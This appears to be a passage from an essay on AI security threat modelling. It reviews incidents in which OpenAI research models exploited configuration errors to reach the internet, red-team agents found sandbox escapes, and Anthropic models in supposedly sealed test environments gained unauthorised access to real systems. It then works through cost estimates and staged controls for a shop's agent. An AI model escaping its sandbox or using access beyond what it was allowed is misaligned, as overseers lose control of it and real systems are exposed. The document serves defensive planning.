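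Besides the break-in, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, but that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so one bad assumption does not account for the whole delay.

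In September, after the first round of repairs, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the rebuilt environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before resuming training.

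OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes this newer approach as building "an offline world". This approach changes the design, whereas the July repairs first removed individual weaknesses. The new design may also have gaps. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported other vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

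Anthropic's July incidents involved a simpler mistake. An outside company had built test environments that were meant to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic's models, which had been told they were in a simulation, gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on the configuration as a single layer of defence, and that it also needed separate checks that the environment was sealed and monitoring that could intervene.

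The company paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

Investigating the incidents added to the work. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this search found no further cases as serious. A reliable record of which tests had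 internet access would presumably have made the first search much easier. Teams tend to leave this kind of investigation out when they estimate *L*.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This is the largest figure in either company's account. The work began in early April, so the July incidents didn't cause it. Anthropic started it because it had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Most teams had finished by early summer. If each engineer spent two months on it, the total would be 25 years of work, though Anthropic doesn't say how long they spent on average.

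Anthropic can reasonably call this work proactive because it came before the incidents were discovered, although the systems it repaired had already been designed. Engineers had to retire old configurations and shared services, and reduce the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data. Anthropic acknowledges that the work left out evaluations, especially those run by other companies, which is where the incidents happened.

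### Would early threat modelling have prevented these costs?

The cases show that correcting an isolation assumption late can halt valuable work for weeks, so *L* in the formula can be very large. They provide almost no evidence about *p*, because companies whose untested assumptions caused no trouble don't publish incident reports. They also can't provide an estimate of *d*, because nobody knows how often a threat-modelling team would have questioned the assumption.

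The need to show the shared service on a diagram is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI's engineers had considered uncontrolled outbound traffic and built controls against it, based on how they understood the threat at the time, but they underestimated how capable and persistent the agents would be. A threat modelling session at the start of the project would have relied on the same understanding, and might have recorded an escape through an unknown flaw as possible but unlikely.

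Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anybody will fix it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Staff who let an evaluation continue after an alert about real activity might also have put off dealing with a hypothetical threat. The formula can include the chance of a repair as another probability. If there is only a 60% chance that somebody repairs a flaw the exercise finds, the 30-hour saving in the earlier example becomes a 6-hour loss.

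A convincing test would need similar projects that differed mainly in when they did their security work, with a record of the hours each spent on prevention, repair and investigation. Two companies that changed their models, monitoring, staffing and infrastructure within a few months can't provide that comparison. Their experience still suggests that a 60-hour exercise is worthwhile for a system that could halt a company's main work, because even a small chance of preventing a month's delay would justify the time.

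### Controls for a design that nobody builds

Early work can also create waste. Suppose the shop's engineers had spent 80 hours building detailed permissions for every tool in the single-agent design, and the team had then chosen the split design. In the split design, the model that reads tickets has no tools, so most of those permissions would have been useless. The engineers might have argued for keeping the riskier design because they had already done the work.

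The formula should therefore subtract the hours the team can expect to waste on abandoned controls. If the controls take 80 hours to build and there is a 50% chance that the team will drop the design they were built for, the expected waste is 40 hours. That turns the 30-hour saving into a 10-hour loss. A control that the team keeps can also be premature if it is expensive to run. Monitoring that adds 20% to a computing bill is hard to justify for a prototype that handles only invented tickets.

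The sensible response is to separate thinking about a threat from building a defence against it. Crossing out a tool on a whiteboard costs nothing if the design changes the next day. The shop could model lightly at first and add detail as the design settles, with illustrative times like these:

| Point in the project | Time | What the team examines | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several designs are still possible | 4 hours | Unacceptable outcomes and choices that are hard to reverse | Nothing that only one design would need |
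| The team has chosen a design | 16 hours | Every data flow that crosses a trust boundary | Separate credentials and the check before each refund |
| Real customers or money are about to be involved | 40 hours | The full threat list, including combinations of small failures | Final limits, monitoring and tests with hostile tickets |

The total is still 60 hours if the project goes ahead. If half of projects stop after the first session, the average falls to 32 hours (4 + 0.5 × 56), because the team does the detailed work only for systems it will build. Tuma and colleagues found that people who considered risk first identified more high-priority threats, which gives some support to a short opening session on the worst outcomes. But they did not compare light early modelling with a full exercise at the start, so these savings are calculated rather than measured.

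A light session will also miss things. Four hours with a rough sketch probably wouldn't reveal that a customer's delivery note can reach the prompt through the order database. This should come up in the second session, once the engineers have drawn the actual data flows, and fixing it would still be fairly easy because no customer depends on the system yet. But the first session has to cover the choice of training data, even if everything else about the model is undecided, because the analyst might train a model before the second session.

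Some controls are worth building early because almost any design will need them. Whichever of the three designs the shop chooses, it needs a record of where its data came from, a separate identity for each program and a log the agent can't alter. Regular checkpoints are useful for any model it trains. Rules that depend on a particular tool or sequence of steps can wait until the team knows the design will include it.

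If the team waits, the later sessions may never happen. A prototype starts answering a few real customers, staff come to rely on it, and the team postpones the detailed review because stopping the system would cause trouble. The shop can prevent this by requiring each session before the project gets something it needs. The data custodian could refuse access to real tickets until the second session is complete, and the head of finance could withhold the live payment credentials until the third.
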